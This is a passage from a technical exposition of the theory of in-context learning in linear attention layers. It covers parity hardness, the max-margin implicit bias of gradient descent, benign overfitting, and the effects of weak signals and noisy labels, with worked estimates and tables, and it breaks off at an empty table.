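The first term reflects a bias from pretraining. The layer multiplies its estimate by the inverse of $\Gamma$, the matrix from the first section, which contains an extra multiple of the identity when $N$ is finite. This shrinks the estimate most in the weakest directions, and a longer test prompt does not reduce this shrinkage. The second term comes from random variation in the test prompt's inputs. Going from the flat spectrum to the long-tailed one multiplies the first term by about 7.6 and the second by about 2.8.

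The bound treats every direction as equal to the weakest one, so it exaggerates the gap. When $M = N$, the exact error simplifies to $\sum_i (1 - \lambda_i/\gamma_i)$, where $\lambda_i$ and $\gamma_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Lambda$ and $\Gamma$. With 20 examples per prompt, the flat spectrum gives 35% of the error of always guessing zero, and the long-tailed spectrum gives 43%.

The order reverses for predicted labels, where the error is 35% for the flat spectrum and 32% for the long-tailed one. Each direction now counts in proportion to its variance, and the weights that the layer estimates badly have little effect on the labels. $H$ therefore measures how hard it is to recover the rule, and it can give the wrong order for how hard it is to predict labels.

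The measure is also sensitive to directions that hardly matter. Adding an eleventh direction with variance 0.001 to the long-tailed task would raise $H$ from 29 to about 2,930. If that variance were exactly zero, $H$ would stay at 29, because in that case Javanmard and colleagues use the smallest nonzero eigenvalue.

$H$ is more useful for judging how much computation a task needs. Javanmard and colleagues also let the model feed its estimate back into the prompt and refine it over $k$ steps. For long test prompts, the error bound is roughly $d\,(1 + N/(1+H))^{-2k}$. With $N = 20$, each step divides the bound by about 8 for the flat spectrum but only by about 3 for the long-tailed one.

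### Rough functions

So far the rule behind each task has been linear. For more general functions, *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (Ma, Wang and Samworth, 2025) measures difficulty by a smoothness level $\beta$, roughly the number of derivatives the function has. With $d$ inputs, the best achievable squared error shrinks in proportion to $M^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$. If the function depends on only $r$ linear combinations of the inputs, $r$ replaces $d$ in the exponent.

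For a function of five inputs with $\beta = 2$, cutting the error by a factor of 100 takes about 32,000 times as many examples. With $\beta = 4$, it takes about 1,800 times as many, because a smoother function lets a model infer more about the query from examples further away. If $\beta = 2$ but the effective dimension is one, it takes about 320 times as many.

### Parity and computational hardness

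In all these cases, the difficulty depends on how much information the examples contain. A parity task can be difficult even when the examples contain plenty of information, because many learners cannot use that information. Its inputs are strings of $d$ bits, and the label is 1 if the number of ones at certain hidden positions is odd, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the three-bit string 111 has the label 0, while 110 and 011 have the label 1. The strings 111 and 110 differ only in the last bit but have different labels, so the last position is one of the hidden ones. In 011, the first bit is 0 and the last bit accounts for the label, so the middle position is not hidden. In 110, the last bit is 0 and the middle position doesn't count, so the label must come from the first position. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, finds the hidden positions among $d$ bits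 with slightly more than $d$ examples. If only $k$ positions matter, *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) gives a statistical minimum on the order of $k \log d$ examples.

Many learners, however, use data only through averages. Gradient descent, for instance, follows the average gradient. Any two different parities are uncorrelated over random inputs, so an average that is informative about one gives almost no information about most of the others. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that a learner restricted to such averages needs either exponentially many of them or exponentially high precision. A single linear attention layer also uses its prompt through an average. With bits and labels written as ±1, the average of $y_i x_i$ tends to zero for any parity of two or more positions, so no choice of $W$ lets the layer learn such a parity.

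These lower bounds do not rule out that some particular parity is easy. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that no parity with many hidden positions is easy for a standard kind of network, with one hidden layer and ordinary random starting weights, trained by gradient descent with added noise. Training makes almost no progress unless the number of steps is exponential in the number of hidden positions, even though such a network can represent the parity exactly with one more hidden unit than there are hidden positions.

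Shoshani and Shamir also note that gradient descent can learn any parity if the architecture and starting point are contrived enough. Computational hardness therefore depends on the learner as well as the task. The learner's memory also matters. *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* (2016) proves that any algorithm for learning parities needs either $d^2/25$ bits of memory or exponentially many examples.

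Shoshani and Shamir's result concerns training a network's weights on a single parity function. A transformer could in principle run Gaussian elimination on the examples in its prompt, but pretraining would first have to produce weights that do so. Parity is therefore a useful test in later experiments on which procedures transformers learn.

### Two tasks that trade places

Two tasks in 100 dimensions each come with 110 correctly labeled examples. One is a parity with 50 hidden positions, and the other has two Gaussian classes with $R = 1$.

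Parity is easier than the Gaussian task when difficulty is judged by what the examples reveal. Elimination identifies the hidden positions with a probability above 99.9%, and it makes no mistakes once it has identified them. On the Gaussian task, even the best possible rule mislabels about 24% of queries, and a longer prompt cannot lower that error rate below 16%.

The Gaussian task is computationally easier than the parity task. Its best rule is an average, which one linear attention layer can compute, while the same layer learns essentially nothing about the parity. If harder pretraining tasks push a model towards a different procedure, these two tasks do so differently, because the parity requires a new kind of computation, while a model that averages is already using the best procedure for the Gaussian task.

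Label noise widens this gap. If a quarter of the context labels are wrong, averaging needs about 440 examples instead of 110 to identify the true Gaussian classes equally well. Elimination is hurt more because it adds labels together, and *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* shows how quickly the errors build up. At this noise rate, a sum of $s$ labels is wrong with probability $\frac12 - (\frac12)^{s+1}$, or 49.95% for ten labels. The paper's algorithm takes $2^{O(d/\log d)}$ steps, which is faster than trying every parity but still impractical for large $d$. It is unknown whether a polynomial-time method exists, and *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) still has to assume that none does.

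## Easy pretraining tasks and the margin theory

Averaging is the best rule for Gaussian classes with clean labels, and Frei and Vardi proved that pretraining on such tasks produces something close to it when the tasks are easy. Their pretraining set has $B$ tasks. The centre $\mu_\tau$ of task $\tau$ lies in a random direction at a distance $R$ from the origin, where $R$ is well above $\sqrt d$, and every label is correct. When $d = 10{,}000$, the noise in an input has a length of about 100 and the centre a length of several hundred, so one labeled example is nearly enough to solve the task.

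The model is the reduced linear attention layer, which multiplies the average of the labeled examples by $W$ and then by the query. For task $\tau$, let $\hat\mu_\tau$ be that average, $x_\tau$ the query and $y_\tau$ the query's label. Gradient descent adjusts $W$ to lower the logistic loss on the $B$ queries.

### One data point per task

The model gets the query of task $\tau$ right when the score $y_\tau \hat\mu_\tau^\top W x_\tau$ is positive. This score is linear in $W$. If we write the $d^2$ entries of $W$ as one long vector, the score is the inner product of that vector with the entries of the matrix

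$$\Phi_\tau = y_\tau\, \hat\mu_\tau x_\tau^\top.$$

Pretraining is therefore ordinary logistic regression on $B$ data points, each of which is a whole task with its prompt and query combined into one matrix.

When some $W$ gets every query right, this regression has no finite solution, as in the small prompt of the first section. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where gradient descent goes instead. With small enough steps, and from any starting point, the weights after $t$ steps are

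$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t),$$

where $\hat w$ is the max-margin solution and $\rho(t)$ grows far more slowly than $\log t$, if it grows at all. The weights get longer forever, but their direction converges to that of $\hat w$.

This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. A data point with a large score $s$ has a weight of about $e^{-s}$ in the gradient, so a point with a score of 10 counts about 22,000 times as much as one with a score of 20. As the weights grow, all the scores grow, and so do the gaps between them. Eventually only the points with the smallest scores matter, and these are the support vectors of the max-margin problem.

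The loss has no margin term, so researchers call this preference an implicit bias of gradient descent. The bias depends on the loss and the optimiser. Nacson, Savarese and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that it holds for a large family of losses whose tails fall faster than any polynomial, but not for heavier tails. Soudry and colleagues found that Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's steps, converged to a different separating rule on a simple dataset. Gradient descent also converges slowly. For almost all datasets, the distance to the max-margin direction after $t$ steps shrinks like $1/\log t$, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps.

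Applied to pretraining, the theorem means that $W$ converges in direction to the solution of

$$\min_U \|U\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_\tau\, \hat\mu_\tau^\top U x_\tau \ge 1 \ \text{ for every task } \tau,$$

where the Frobenius norm $\|U\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is the smallest matrix that gets every pretraining query right with a score of at least 1, or equivalently the one with the largest pretraining margin. From here on, $W$ stands for this solution.

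### Why the solution resembles the identity matrix

The optimality conditions for a problem of this kind give the solution a simple form:

$$W = \sum_{\tau=1}^{B} \lambda_\tau\, y_\tau\, \hat\mu_\tau x_\tau^\top, \qquad \lambda_\tau \ge 0,$$

with $\lambda_\tau = 0$ for any task whose score is above 1. So $W$ is a weighted sum over tasks. Frei and Vardi never compute the individual weights. They only bound the sum of the weights, the trace of $W$ and its Frobenius norm.

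The proof starts with the identity matrix $I$. Its score on a task is $y_\tau\hat\mu_\tau^\top x_\tau$, which is $R^2$ plus some noise. On easy tasks the noise is less than half of $R^2$, so the matrix $2I/R^2$ satisfies every constraint. This matrix has Frobenius norm $2\sqrt d/R^2$. Since $W$ has the smallest Frobenius norm of any matrix that satisfies the constraints, its norm is at most $2\sqrt d/R^2$.

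This also limits the sum of the weights to $4d/R^4$, because each task adds between $\frac12\lambda_\tau R^2$ and $\frac32\lambda_\tau R^2$ to the trace of $W$. The trace of any matrix is at most $\sqrt d$ times its Frobenius norm.

For a bound in the other direction, consider the score of a single task. Its own weight contributes at most $\frac32 R^4\lambda_\tau$. Every other task $q$ contributes at most about $\lambda_q R^4/d$, up to logarithmic factors, because random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The total has to reach 1. If some task has a very small weight, the other tasks have to make up the difference, so their weights must add up to roughly $d/R^4$. If no task has a very small weight, then $B$ moderate weights add up to roughly $d/R^4$ anyway, provided $B$ is at least proportional to $d$. Up to logarithmic factors, then,

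$$\sum_\tau \lambda_\tau \approx \frac{d}{R^4}, \qquad \operatorname{tr}(W) \approx \frac{d}{R^2}, \qquad \|W\|_F \approx \frac{\sqrt d}{R^2}.$$

The matrix $I/R^2$ has exactly this trace and this norm. If $W$ were equal to it, the model would be the averaging classifier.

### How close to averaging?

Frei and Vardi point out that $W$ is not a multiple of the identity, and their bounds allow a fairly large difference. We can estimate this difference when the signal is very strong, because the noise is then negligible and $\Phi_\tau$ is close to $\mu_\tau\mu_\tau^\top$. The inner product of this matrix with itself is $R^4$, and its inner product with another task's matrix is $(\mu_\tau^\top\mu_q)^2$, which averages $R^4/d$. If all tasks have the same weight $\lambda$, each has a score of about $\lambda R^4(1+B/d)$. Choosing $\lambda$ to make this score equal to 1 approximately satisfies all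 the optimality conditions, as long as $B$ is far below $d^2$.

So on easy tasks nearly every task is a support vector, and all of them count about equally. The cosine of the angle between $W$ and the identity, with both treated as long vectors, comes out as

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(W)}{\sqrt d\,\|W\|_F} \approx \sqrt{\frac{B}{B+d}}.$$

The same number is roughly the cosine of the angle between the average in a new prompt and the weight vector that the model builds from it. With as many tasks as dimensions, that angle is 45 degrees, a large departure from pure averaging. A longer prompt can often compensate, because the part of the weight vector that doesn't lie along the average has an essentially random direction, so it adds noise to the score without favouring either class. The last column of the table gives the number of context examples needed for a 2% error on test tasks with a signal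 of 5 in 10,000 dimensions.

| Pretraining tasks | Cosine with the identity | Examples for a 2% error |
|---|---|---|
| $B = d/10$ | 0.30 | out of reach (error stays above 6%) |
| $B = d$ | 0.71 | 200 |
| $B = 10d$ | 0.95 | 90 |
| Exact averaging | 1 | 80 |

With unlimited tasks, the match becomes exact by symmetry. Rysmakhanov and colleagues give the argument for a related model with a small penalty on large weights. Rotating all the inputs of a task gives another task that is equally likely, so rotating $W$ in the same way can't change its expected loss. The best $W$ is unique, so it must stay the same under every rotation, which means it is a multiple of the identity.

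### Two different margins

In Frei and Vardi's theorem, gradient descent maximises a margin during pretraining, over the entries of $W$, with one constraint for each task's query. No constraint requires the model to label the context examples correctly. After pretraining, the model only averages the labeled examples and multiplies by a fixed matrix, so it doesn't find a max-margin classifier for each prompt. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng, 2026) therefore misdescribes the result as "transformers implementing a max-margin type classifier in its forward pass".

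On the two-example prompt from earlier, a model with $W$ equal to the identity mislabels the context example (1, −1), while a max-margin classifier labels it correctly. Further pretraining will never correct this, because a larger multiple of the identity gives the same labels.

Frei and Vardi use the large pretraining margin only to find the trace and norm of $W$, and then calculate directly how a matrix with that trace and norm performs on a new task. They don't use standard generalisation bounds. According to Vardi's survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), those bounds imply that predictors with a large margin generalise well, which can explain why gradient descent finds good solutions.

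### The generalisation theorem

The new task has a centre at distance $\tilde R$ and a prompt with $M$ examples, and each label is flipped with probability $p$, which must be below one half by a fixed amount. With noise of variance 1 in every direction, the theorem bounds the probability that the model's answer differs from the query's label by

$$p + 2e^{-cM} + 2e^{-c\rho\sqrt d} + 4e^{-c\rho\tilde R} + 2e^{-c\rho\tilde R^2\sqrt{M/d}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\min(B/d,\,1)}{\log^2(2B^2/\delta)}.$$

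Here $c$ is an unspecified positive constant. The bound holds with probability at least $1-10\delta$ over the choice of pretraining tasks. If no labels are flipped, the first two terms drop out.

Each term covers one way of going wrong:

- The query's own label may be flipped, which no rule can predict. This has probability $p$.
- In a short prompt, wrong labels may by chance be about as common as right ones. The term $2e^{-cM}$ covers this.
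- The new centre may point in a direction that $W$ handles badly, so that $\mu^\top W\mu$ is far below its mean of $\tilde R^2\operatorname{tr}(W)/d$. In high dimensions this is very unlikely, hence $2e^{-c\rho\sqrt d}$.
- Noise in the query or in the average may happen to line up with the centre after multiplication by $W$. These two cases give $4e^{-c\rho\tilde R}$.
- The noise in the average may line up with the noise in the query. A longer prompt has a less noisy average, so $M$ appears in the last exponent.

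The exponents $\tilde R$ and $\tilde R^2\sqrt{M/d}$ are the square roots of the two exponents in Giraud and Verzelen's lower bound. Up to constants and logarithms, the theorem therefore gives the right conditions for learning, which are a signal somewhat above 1 and about $d/\tilde R^4$ examples. However, it overstates the error once those conditions hold.

The number of pretraining tasks, $B$, affects the bound through $\rho$. Once $B$ reaches $d$, more tasks no longer improve the bound. With fewer tasks, $\rho\sqrt d$ still has to be large, which requires about $\sqrt d$ tasks, up to logarithmic factors, and a correspondingly strong test signal. The estimate of the angle also implies that a small $B$ is tolerable if the test tasks are easy enough, since a cosine of 0.3 only shrinks the useful part of the score relative to the noise.

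The pretraining signal $R$ doesn't appear in the bound. It affects the size of $W$, which is proportional to $1/R^2$, but multiplying $W$ by a positive number doesn't change the sign of a score, so the test signal can be far weaker than the pretraining signal. In 10,000 dimensions, a model pretrained at $R = 1{,}000$ can classify tasks with $\tilde R = 5$ if the prompt is long enough, because averaging works at both strengths.

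A model that averages can tolerate flipped labels for a similar reason. Flipped labels shrink the signal in the average but don't change its direction. The model therefore doesn't need wrong labels in its pretraining data to tolerate them, although it does nothing to detect them.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof relies on all of the following:

- The model is a single linear attention layer with some of its weights fixed at 0 or 1, which makes the score linear in $W$. For less restricted linear models, known results guarantee only that gradient descent approaches a point satisfying the optimality conditions, which need not be the best solution.
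- Pretraining uses the logistic or exponential loss and gradient descent with small steps, and it runs forever.
- The two classes are equally common and lie opposite each other across the origin. Their noise is Gaussian, with the same covariance in pretraining and at test time, and the centres are equally likely to point in any direction.
- All pretraining labels are correct.
- $R$ is at least $C\sqrt d$ for a large constant $C$. (For noise that varies unequally between directions, a more general condition replaces this one.)
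- The number of tasks is at least a chosen fraction of $d$, and at most polynomial in $d$.
- The dimension is at least $C\log^4(2B^2/\delta)$.

The length of the pretraining prompts hardly matters, and one context example per task is enough when the noise is equal in all directions. Magen and Vardi later relaxed the condition on $R$.

Because of its constants, the theorem applies only in very high dimensions. The proof requires $C > 8$, so in 10,000 dimensions $R$ must exceed 800. The last condition is much harder to meet. With $B = d = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the fourth power of the logarithm is about 460,000, so the condition fails even with $C = 1$. With the same $C$ and $\delta$, and as many tasks as dimensions, it would first hold at around 1.8 million dimensions. At realistic sizes, the theorem indicates how the quantities scale, but its guarantee doesn't apply.

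### Benign overfitting in context

A model overfits in context if it repeats a wrong label from its prompt when that example is the query. The overfitting is benign if the model still gives correct outputs for new queries. Frei and Vardi illustrate this with a prompt that pairs France with Paris, the UK with Glasgow and the USA with DC. A model that overfits benignly outputs "Glasgow" for the UK but "Ottawa" for Canada, which isn't in the prompt. Their theorem itself is about Gaussian classes.

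Benign overfitting usually refers to a network's weights. *Understanding Generalization in Transformers* (2025), for example, studies a two-layer transformer trained on flipped labels and finds that the signal-to-noise ratio determines whether the overfitting is benign or harmful. In Frei and Vardi's setting, the weights are learned from clean data and then fixed. The model repeats a wrong label because the mislabeled example is part of the average it uses to predict.

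To see how, take $W$ to be the identity and suppose that $m$ of the $M$ context labels are wrong. Let $x_k$ be one of the mislabeled inputs and $y_k$ its wrong label. If $x_k$ is also the query, the score in favour of the wrong label, multiplied by $M$, is

$$\|x_k\|^2 + \sum_{i\ne k} y_i y_k\, x_i^\top x_k \;\approx\; d - (M-2m)\,\tilde R^2.$$

The first term is the example's inner product with itself, which always favours that example's given label. Its size is about $d + \tilde R^2$, mostly from noise. The other examples mostly carry correct labels, so when the given label is wrong, they push the prediction toward the correct one in proportion to $\tilde R^2$. The model repeats the wrong label when $\tilde R$ is below about $\sqrt{d/(M-2m)}$.

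A new input has no such term, so its predicted label depends on the signal in the average. If $\tilde R$ is large enough for averaging to work but too small to outweigh the $d$ in the formula, the model repeats the wrong labels it was given and still classifies new inputs well. Frei and Vardi prove that both happen with high probability when $M$ is a large constant and $\tilde R = d^\beta$ with $\beta$ between ¼ and ½. For $d = 10{,}000$, $\tilde R$ is then between about 10 and 100.

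The exact limits depend on the prompt. The values in this table are normal approximations for an averaging classifier in 10,000 dimensions, with 20 context examples, four of them mislabeled.

| Test signal $\tilde R$ | Error on new inputs (true class) | Wrong context labels repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% | all |
| 5 | 25% | all |
| 10 | 0.5% | all |
| 20 | almost none | all |
| 50 | almost none | none |

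The overfitting is harmful at signal strengths of 2 and 5, and benign at 10 and 20. At 50, the model corrects the wrong labels instead of fitting them. It starts correcting them at a signal strength of $\sqrt{10{,}000/12}$, or about 29. With only three examples, one of them wrong, this threshold would be 100, but the model would need a signal strength of about 20 to classify new inputs with an error near 1%. Both thresholds are lower in longer prompts.

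The first row shows that repeating the context labels is poor evidence of learning. At $\tilde R = 2$ the model reproduces every label in its prompt, including the wrong ones, and is barely better than chance on anything else. A model that contradicts some of its context labels may still have learned the task well.

### The simulations

The theorems describe gradient descent after infinitely many steps, so Frei and Vardi also trained the model for 300 steps, with a step size of 0.01 and all weights starting at zero. The pretraining tasks had $R = 5\sqrt d$ and 40 context examples each. Results averaged over 2,500 test tasks followed the predicted pattern. With a small $\tilde R$, the model overfitted and did badly on new inputs. With an intermediate $\tilde R$, the overfitting was benign, and with a very large $\tilde R$, the model classified new inputs well without overfitting. Test accuracy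 also improved as the number of pretraining tasks approached $d$, and easier test tasks required fewer pretraining tasks.

Frei and Vardi take this as a sign that 300 steps behave like infinitely many. The settings explain this, even though convergence is as slow as $1/\log t$. Since $W$ starts at zero, all tasks have equal weight in the first step, which sets $W$ to a multiple of the plain average of the matrices $\Phi_\tau$. With $B = d = 1{,}000$, this step gives every pretraining query a score of about 6,000. The next gradient is about $e^{-6000}$ times as large as the first. It rounds to zero in ordinary computer arithmetic, so the other 299 steps change practically nothing.

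The simulations in effect test one gradient step. They agree with the theory because the max-margin solution, like the first step, weights all tasks nearly equally when the tasks are easy, so the two point in almost the same direction. With harder tasks, the weights would be less equal, and the learned procedure could then depend on how long pretraining lasts.

Chandrupatla and colleagues trained the same kind of model on harder data, flipping 20% of the labels in both pretraining and testing. They used 1,500 dimensions and 20 context examples. At a signal of 8.97, the model reproduced 99% of its context labels and predicted 80% of the query labels correctly, the highest possible score when a fifth of them are flipped. An averaging classifier would do about the same, since 8.97 is below the limit of about 11 for a prompt with four wrong labels.

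At a signal of 1.35, the model predicted only about half of the query labels correctly. Averaging would hardly do better with so weak a signal, but it would reproduce nearly all the context labels, and the trained model reproduced only 75% of them. Its $W$ must still have been far from the identity after up to 1,000 steps of 1,500 tasks each, so pretraining had not yet produced an averaging classifier.

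## Weak signal and noisy labels in pretraining

A pretraining signal of 1.35 in 1,500 dimensions is far too weak for Frei and Vardi's theorem, which requires $R$ to be well above $\sqrt d$. Magen and Vardi extended the margin proof to much weaker signals, requiring only that $R^2$ exceed a constant times $\log(B/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. But each pretraining prompt then needs at least about $d/R^2$ examples, whereas one was enough for strong signals. The noise in an average of $N$ examples has length $\sqrt{d/N}$, so when $N = d/R^2$ its length is $R$, the same as the centre's.

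Their tasks may also share a $k$-dimensional subspace, which the model has to discover during pretraining. When $k = d$, the subspace imposes no restriction, and the tasks are the same as Frei and Vardi's.

### Projecting, then averaging

Let $\Pi$ be the projection matrix that keeps the part of a vector inside the subspace and removes the rest. If $W$ is a multiple of $\Pi$, the model discards all the noise outside the subspace, averages what remains of the labeled examples, and compares the query with that average. This procedure is the best possible for these tasks and needs about $k/R^4$ examples instead of $d/R^4$.

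The identity matrix and $\Pi$ both give each pretraining query a score of about $R^2$, but $\Pi$ has a Frobenius norm of only $\sqrt k$, compared with $\sqrt d$ for the identity. Gradient descent converges in direction to the smallest matrix that satisfies the margin constraints, so the norm of $W$ is at most about $\sqrt k/R^2$.

The proof also needs a lower bound on the trace. With a weak signal, noise swamps the contribution of any single task to another task's score, so Magen and Vardi average the constraints over all tasks, and most of the noise cancels. If $S$ is the sum of the weights $\lambda_\tau$, the averaged constraint requires, up to constants,

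$$S\Big(\frac{R^2 d}{B} + \frac{R^4}{k}\Big) \ge 1.$$

The first term is each task's contribution to its own score. It comes mostly from the noise in that task's query and does not help on other tasks. The second term is the tasks' contribution to one another's scores, and it dominates once $B$ exceeds about $dk/R^2$. Then $S$ must be at least about $k/R^4$, and the trace of $W$ within the subspace must be at least about $k/R^2$. The matrix $\Pi/R^2$ has trace exactly $k/R^2$, and its norm matches the upper bound.

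A simpler calculation gives the same number of tasks. The plain average of the matrices $\Phi_\tau$ is $(R^2/k)\,\Pi$ plus noise. The squared norm of the noise, divided by the squared norm of the signal, is about

$$\frac{k\,(R^2 + d/N)(R^2 + d)}{B R^4}.$$

With $N = d/R^2$ and $R$ far below $\sqrt d$, this is roughly $2dk/(BR^2)$. The formula also explains why Chandrupatla and colleagues' model was far from averaging at $R = 1.35$. With $k = d = 1{,}500$ and 20 examples per prompt, signal and noise become equal only at about 50 million tasks, even without flipped labels. They pretrained on at most 1.5 million tasks.

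### The guarantee and the experiment

For a new task with signal $\tilde R$ and $M$ context examples, Magen and Vardi bound the error by

$$6\exp\!\Big(-\frac{c}{\log^2(B/\delta)}\,\min\Big\{1, \sqrt{\tfrac{BR^2}{dk}}\Big\}\,\min\Big\{\sqrt k,\ \tilde R,\ \tilde R^2\sqrt{\tfrac{M}{k}}\Big\}\Big).$$

The first minimum reaches 1 at $dk/R^2$ tasks. The second requires $M$ to be well above $k/\tilde R^4$, so the model does as well, up to logarithmic factors, as a learner that knew the subspace in advance. For a fixed signal-to-noise ratio, the pretraining requirements don't depend on $d$. At a ratio of 0.1 with $k = 100$, about 10,000 tasks of 100 examples each are enough, whether $d$ is ten thousand or a million.

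In their main experiment, $d$ was 500, $k$ was 30 and $B$ was 20,000, with 40 examples in each pretraining prompt. They trained the layer for 200 to 300 steps and compared it with a support vector machine, plain averaging, and averaging after projection onto the true subspace. The layer was more accurate than the support vector machine and plain averaging, and it nearly matched projected averaging. It beat the support vector machine, which finds a max-margin classifier for each prompt, because it had learned in pretraining which directions to ignore.

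The table gives normal approximations for the same dimensions and ten context examples. In the middle row, $W$ is the plain average of the $\Phi_\tau$, as it is early in pretraining.

| Procedure | Error at $R = 2$ | Error at $R = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 29% | 12% |
| Average of $\Phi_\tau$ over 20,000 tasks | 10% | 0.7% |
| Projected averaging | 7% | 0.6% |

The theorem doesn't apply at this size because, even if the unspecified constant were 1, with $\delta = 0.001$ it would require $R^2$ to be both at least 17 and at most 1.8.

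A weak signal therefore makes averaging slower to learn but doesn't replace it with another algorithm. The projection comes from the shared subspace, and the model would learn it from easy tasks too. When the signal is strong, each $\Phi_\tau$ is close to $\mu_\tau\mu_\tau^\top$, which lies within that subspace. The projection matters less on easy tasks because plain averaging already works there.

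Magen and Vardi leave open whether $W$ becomes exactly proportional to $\Pi$ with unlimited tasks. For the logistic loss with a small penalty on large weights, a symmetry argument shows that it does. Reversing the noise outside the subspace, in either the query alone or the context examples alone, gives an equally likely prompt. Because the best $W$ is unique, it must therefore ignore everything outside the subspace. Inside the subspace, the rotation argument from the previous section shows that $W$ must be a multiple of the identity.

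Some queries complicate the max-margin version of the question because they lie on the wrong side of the boundary even for a model that knows the true centre. At $R = 2$, about 2.3% of queries do, which would be about 455 among 20,000 pretraining tasks. A $W$ that fits all of them has to treat them as exceptions, as it would wrong labels.

### When wrong labels can be fitted

Frei and Vardi doubted that any $W$ could satisfy the margin constraints if some pretraining labels were wrong. Whether such a $W$ exists depends mostly on the number of tasks. The matrix $W$ has $d^2$ entries, and pretraining fits them by logistic regression with one data point per task. It is a classical result that a linear rule can almost always fit purely random labels when there are fewer than twice as many points as free parameters, and almost never when there are more. A suitable $W$ should therefore exist for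 up to about $2d^2$ tasks.

Rysmakhanov and colleagues worked out how this limit changes when the labels carry some signal. Each of their tasks has a random unit vector $w$, and the inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. An input $x$ has the label 1 with probability $\sigma(\beta w^\top x)$ and 0 otherwise, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. A larger $\beta$ makes the labels less noisy. At $\beta = 1$, even a classifier that uses the true $w$ mispredicts about 33% of them. This noise mostly affects inputs near the boundary $w^\top x = 0$, unlike random flips.

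Below a critical number of tasks $B_c$, some $W$ fits every query label, so the unpenalised logistic loss has no finite solution. Above it, a finite solution exists. In a slightly simplified form, their formula is

$$\frac{d^2}{B_c} = \min_t\ \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ G - tV)^2\big].$$

Here $G$ is a standard normal random variable. $V$ is the query's score under averaging, rescaled to variance 1, with its sign reversed if the query's label is 0. If the labels are coin flips, $V$ is equally likely to be negative or positive, so the best $t$ is zero and the right-hand side is ½. If averaging tends to agree with the labels, a positive $t$ lowers the minimum and raises $B_c$. The values below come from this formula.

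| Labels | Pretraining prompt length | Critical $B/d^2$ | Tasks at $d = 64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | any | 2 | 8,200 |
| $\beta = 1$ | $4d$ | 2.06 | 8,400 |
| $\beta = 1$ | unlimited | 2.28 | 9,300 |
| No noise | $4d$ | 2.86 | 11,700 |
| No noise | unlimited | no limit | no limit |

The derivation is heuristic because it applies a result for Gaussian data to products of Gaussian vectors. But in simulations with $d = 64$, $\beta = 1$, prompts of length $4d$ and almost no penalty on large weights, the test error rose sharply at a ratio very close to the predicted one.

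A separating $W$ usually exists in the setting that worried Frei and Vardi. In 10,000 dimensions, one usually exists for up to about 200 million tasks, and their theorem mainly concerns task counts near 10,000. A model trained that way would memorise its wrong labels, and it is an open question whether it could still generalise.

### What memorising does to the weights

We can estimate the answer for Gaussian classes with a very strong signal, by repeating the calculation from the previous section with a share $p$ of the query labels flipped. Every task is again a support vector as long as $B$ is far below $d^2$, but the tasks with wrong labels now have larger weights. With $b = B/d$ and $q = 1 - 2p$, the cosine between the max-margin $W$ and the identity satisfies

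$$\cos^2 = \frac{q^2 b}{(1+b)(1 + b - q^2 b)}.$$

With no wrong labels, this reduces to the earlier $B/(B+d)$. After one gradient step from zero, when all tasks still count equally, the squared cosine is instead $q^2b/(1+q^2b)$.

| Pretraining tasks | Clean labels, unlimited training | 20% flipped, one step | 20% flipped, unlimited training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B = d/10$ | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| $B = d$ | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
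| $B = 10d$ | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.21 |

More tasks always bring $W$ closer to averaging when the labels are clean, but with flipped labels and unlimited training, they help only up to about $B = d$. Beyond that, the part of $W$ that fits individual wrong labels grows faster than the part that averages. The number of context examples needed for a new task scales roughly as one over the squared cosine, so at $B = 10d$ the fully trained model would need about 18 times as many as the model after one step.

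The model can still generalise because $W$ keeps a component along the identity and the memorised part points in essentially random directions. But the learned weights now depend heavily on when pretraining stops, whereas on easy tasks with clean labels, the first step and the limit of infinite training gave nearly the same $W$.

### Three sources of error

Above the critical number of tasks, the problem is no longer memorisation but estimating $d^2$ entries from noisy labels. Rysmakhanov and colleagues derived the distribution of the model's output in this regime, in which $B$ grows in proportion to $d^2$ and prompt length in proportion to $d$. We can split $W$ into $aI + E$, where $a$ is the average of its diagonal entries, and write $e^2 = \|E\|_F^2/d$ for the size of the remainder. The output for a new query is then distributed like

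$$a\,C\,g \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{(a^2+e^2)\,d}{2M} + e^2C^2}\;\, g',$$

where $g = w^\top x_{\text{query}}$ determines the true probability of the label, $g'$ is independent standard normal noise, and $C$ is a constant that depends on $\beta$ (about 0.21 at $\beta = 1$). Each term is a different source of error.

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies. The model here outputs the ideal value $\beta g$ multiplied by $aC/\beta$. After pretraining on very many tasks with $\beta = 1$ and prompts of length $4d$, this factor is a little under a quarter, because averages over such prompts are unreliable and a smaller output gives a lower loss. The same model is underconfident on much longer prompts. The scaling does not change which label gets the higher probability.

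**Context noise.** The average in the prompt estimates the direction $w$ with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/M$. With labels of 0 and 1, the average uses only the examples labeled 1, so it needs twice as many examples as it would with labels of ±1 to reach the same accuracy.

**Weight-estimation noise.** The remainder $E$ distorts the average before the model compares it with the query. The term $e^2C^2$ shrinks only with more pretraining tasks, not with a longer prompt. In the numerical solutions, $e^2$ falls roughly as $1/B$.

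With a heavy penalty on large weights, the fitted $W$ is proportional to the plain average over tasks, which makes $e$ easy to calculate. The table shows the share of queries for which the model picks the truly more probable class, using $\beta = 1$ and pretraining prompts of length $4d$.

| Pretraining tasks | Test prompt of $4d$ examples | Unlimited test prompt |
|---|---|---|
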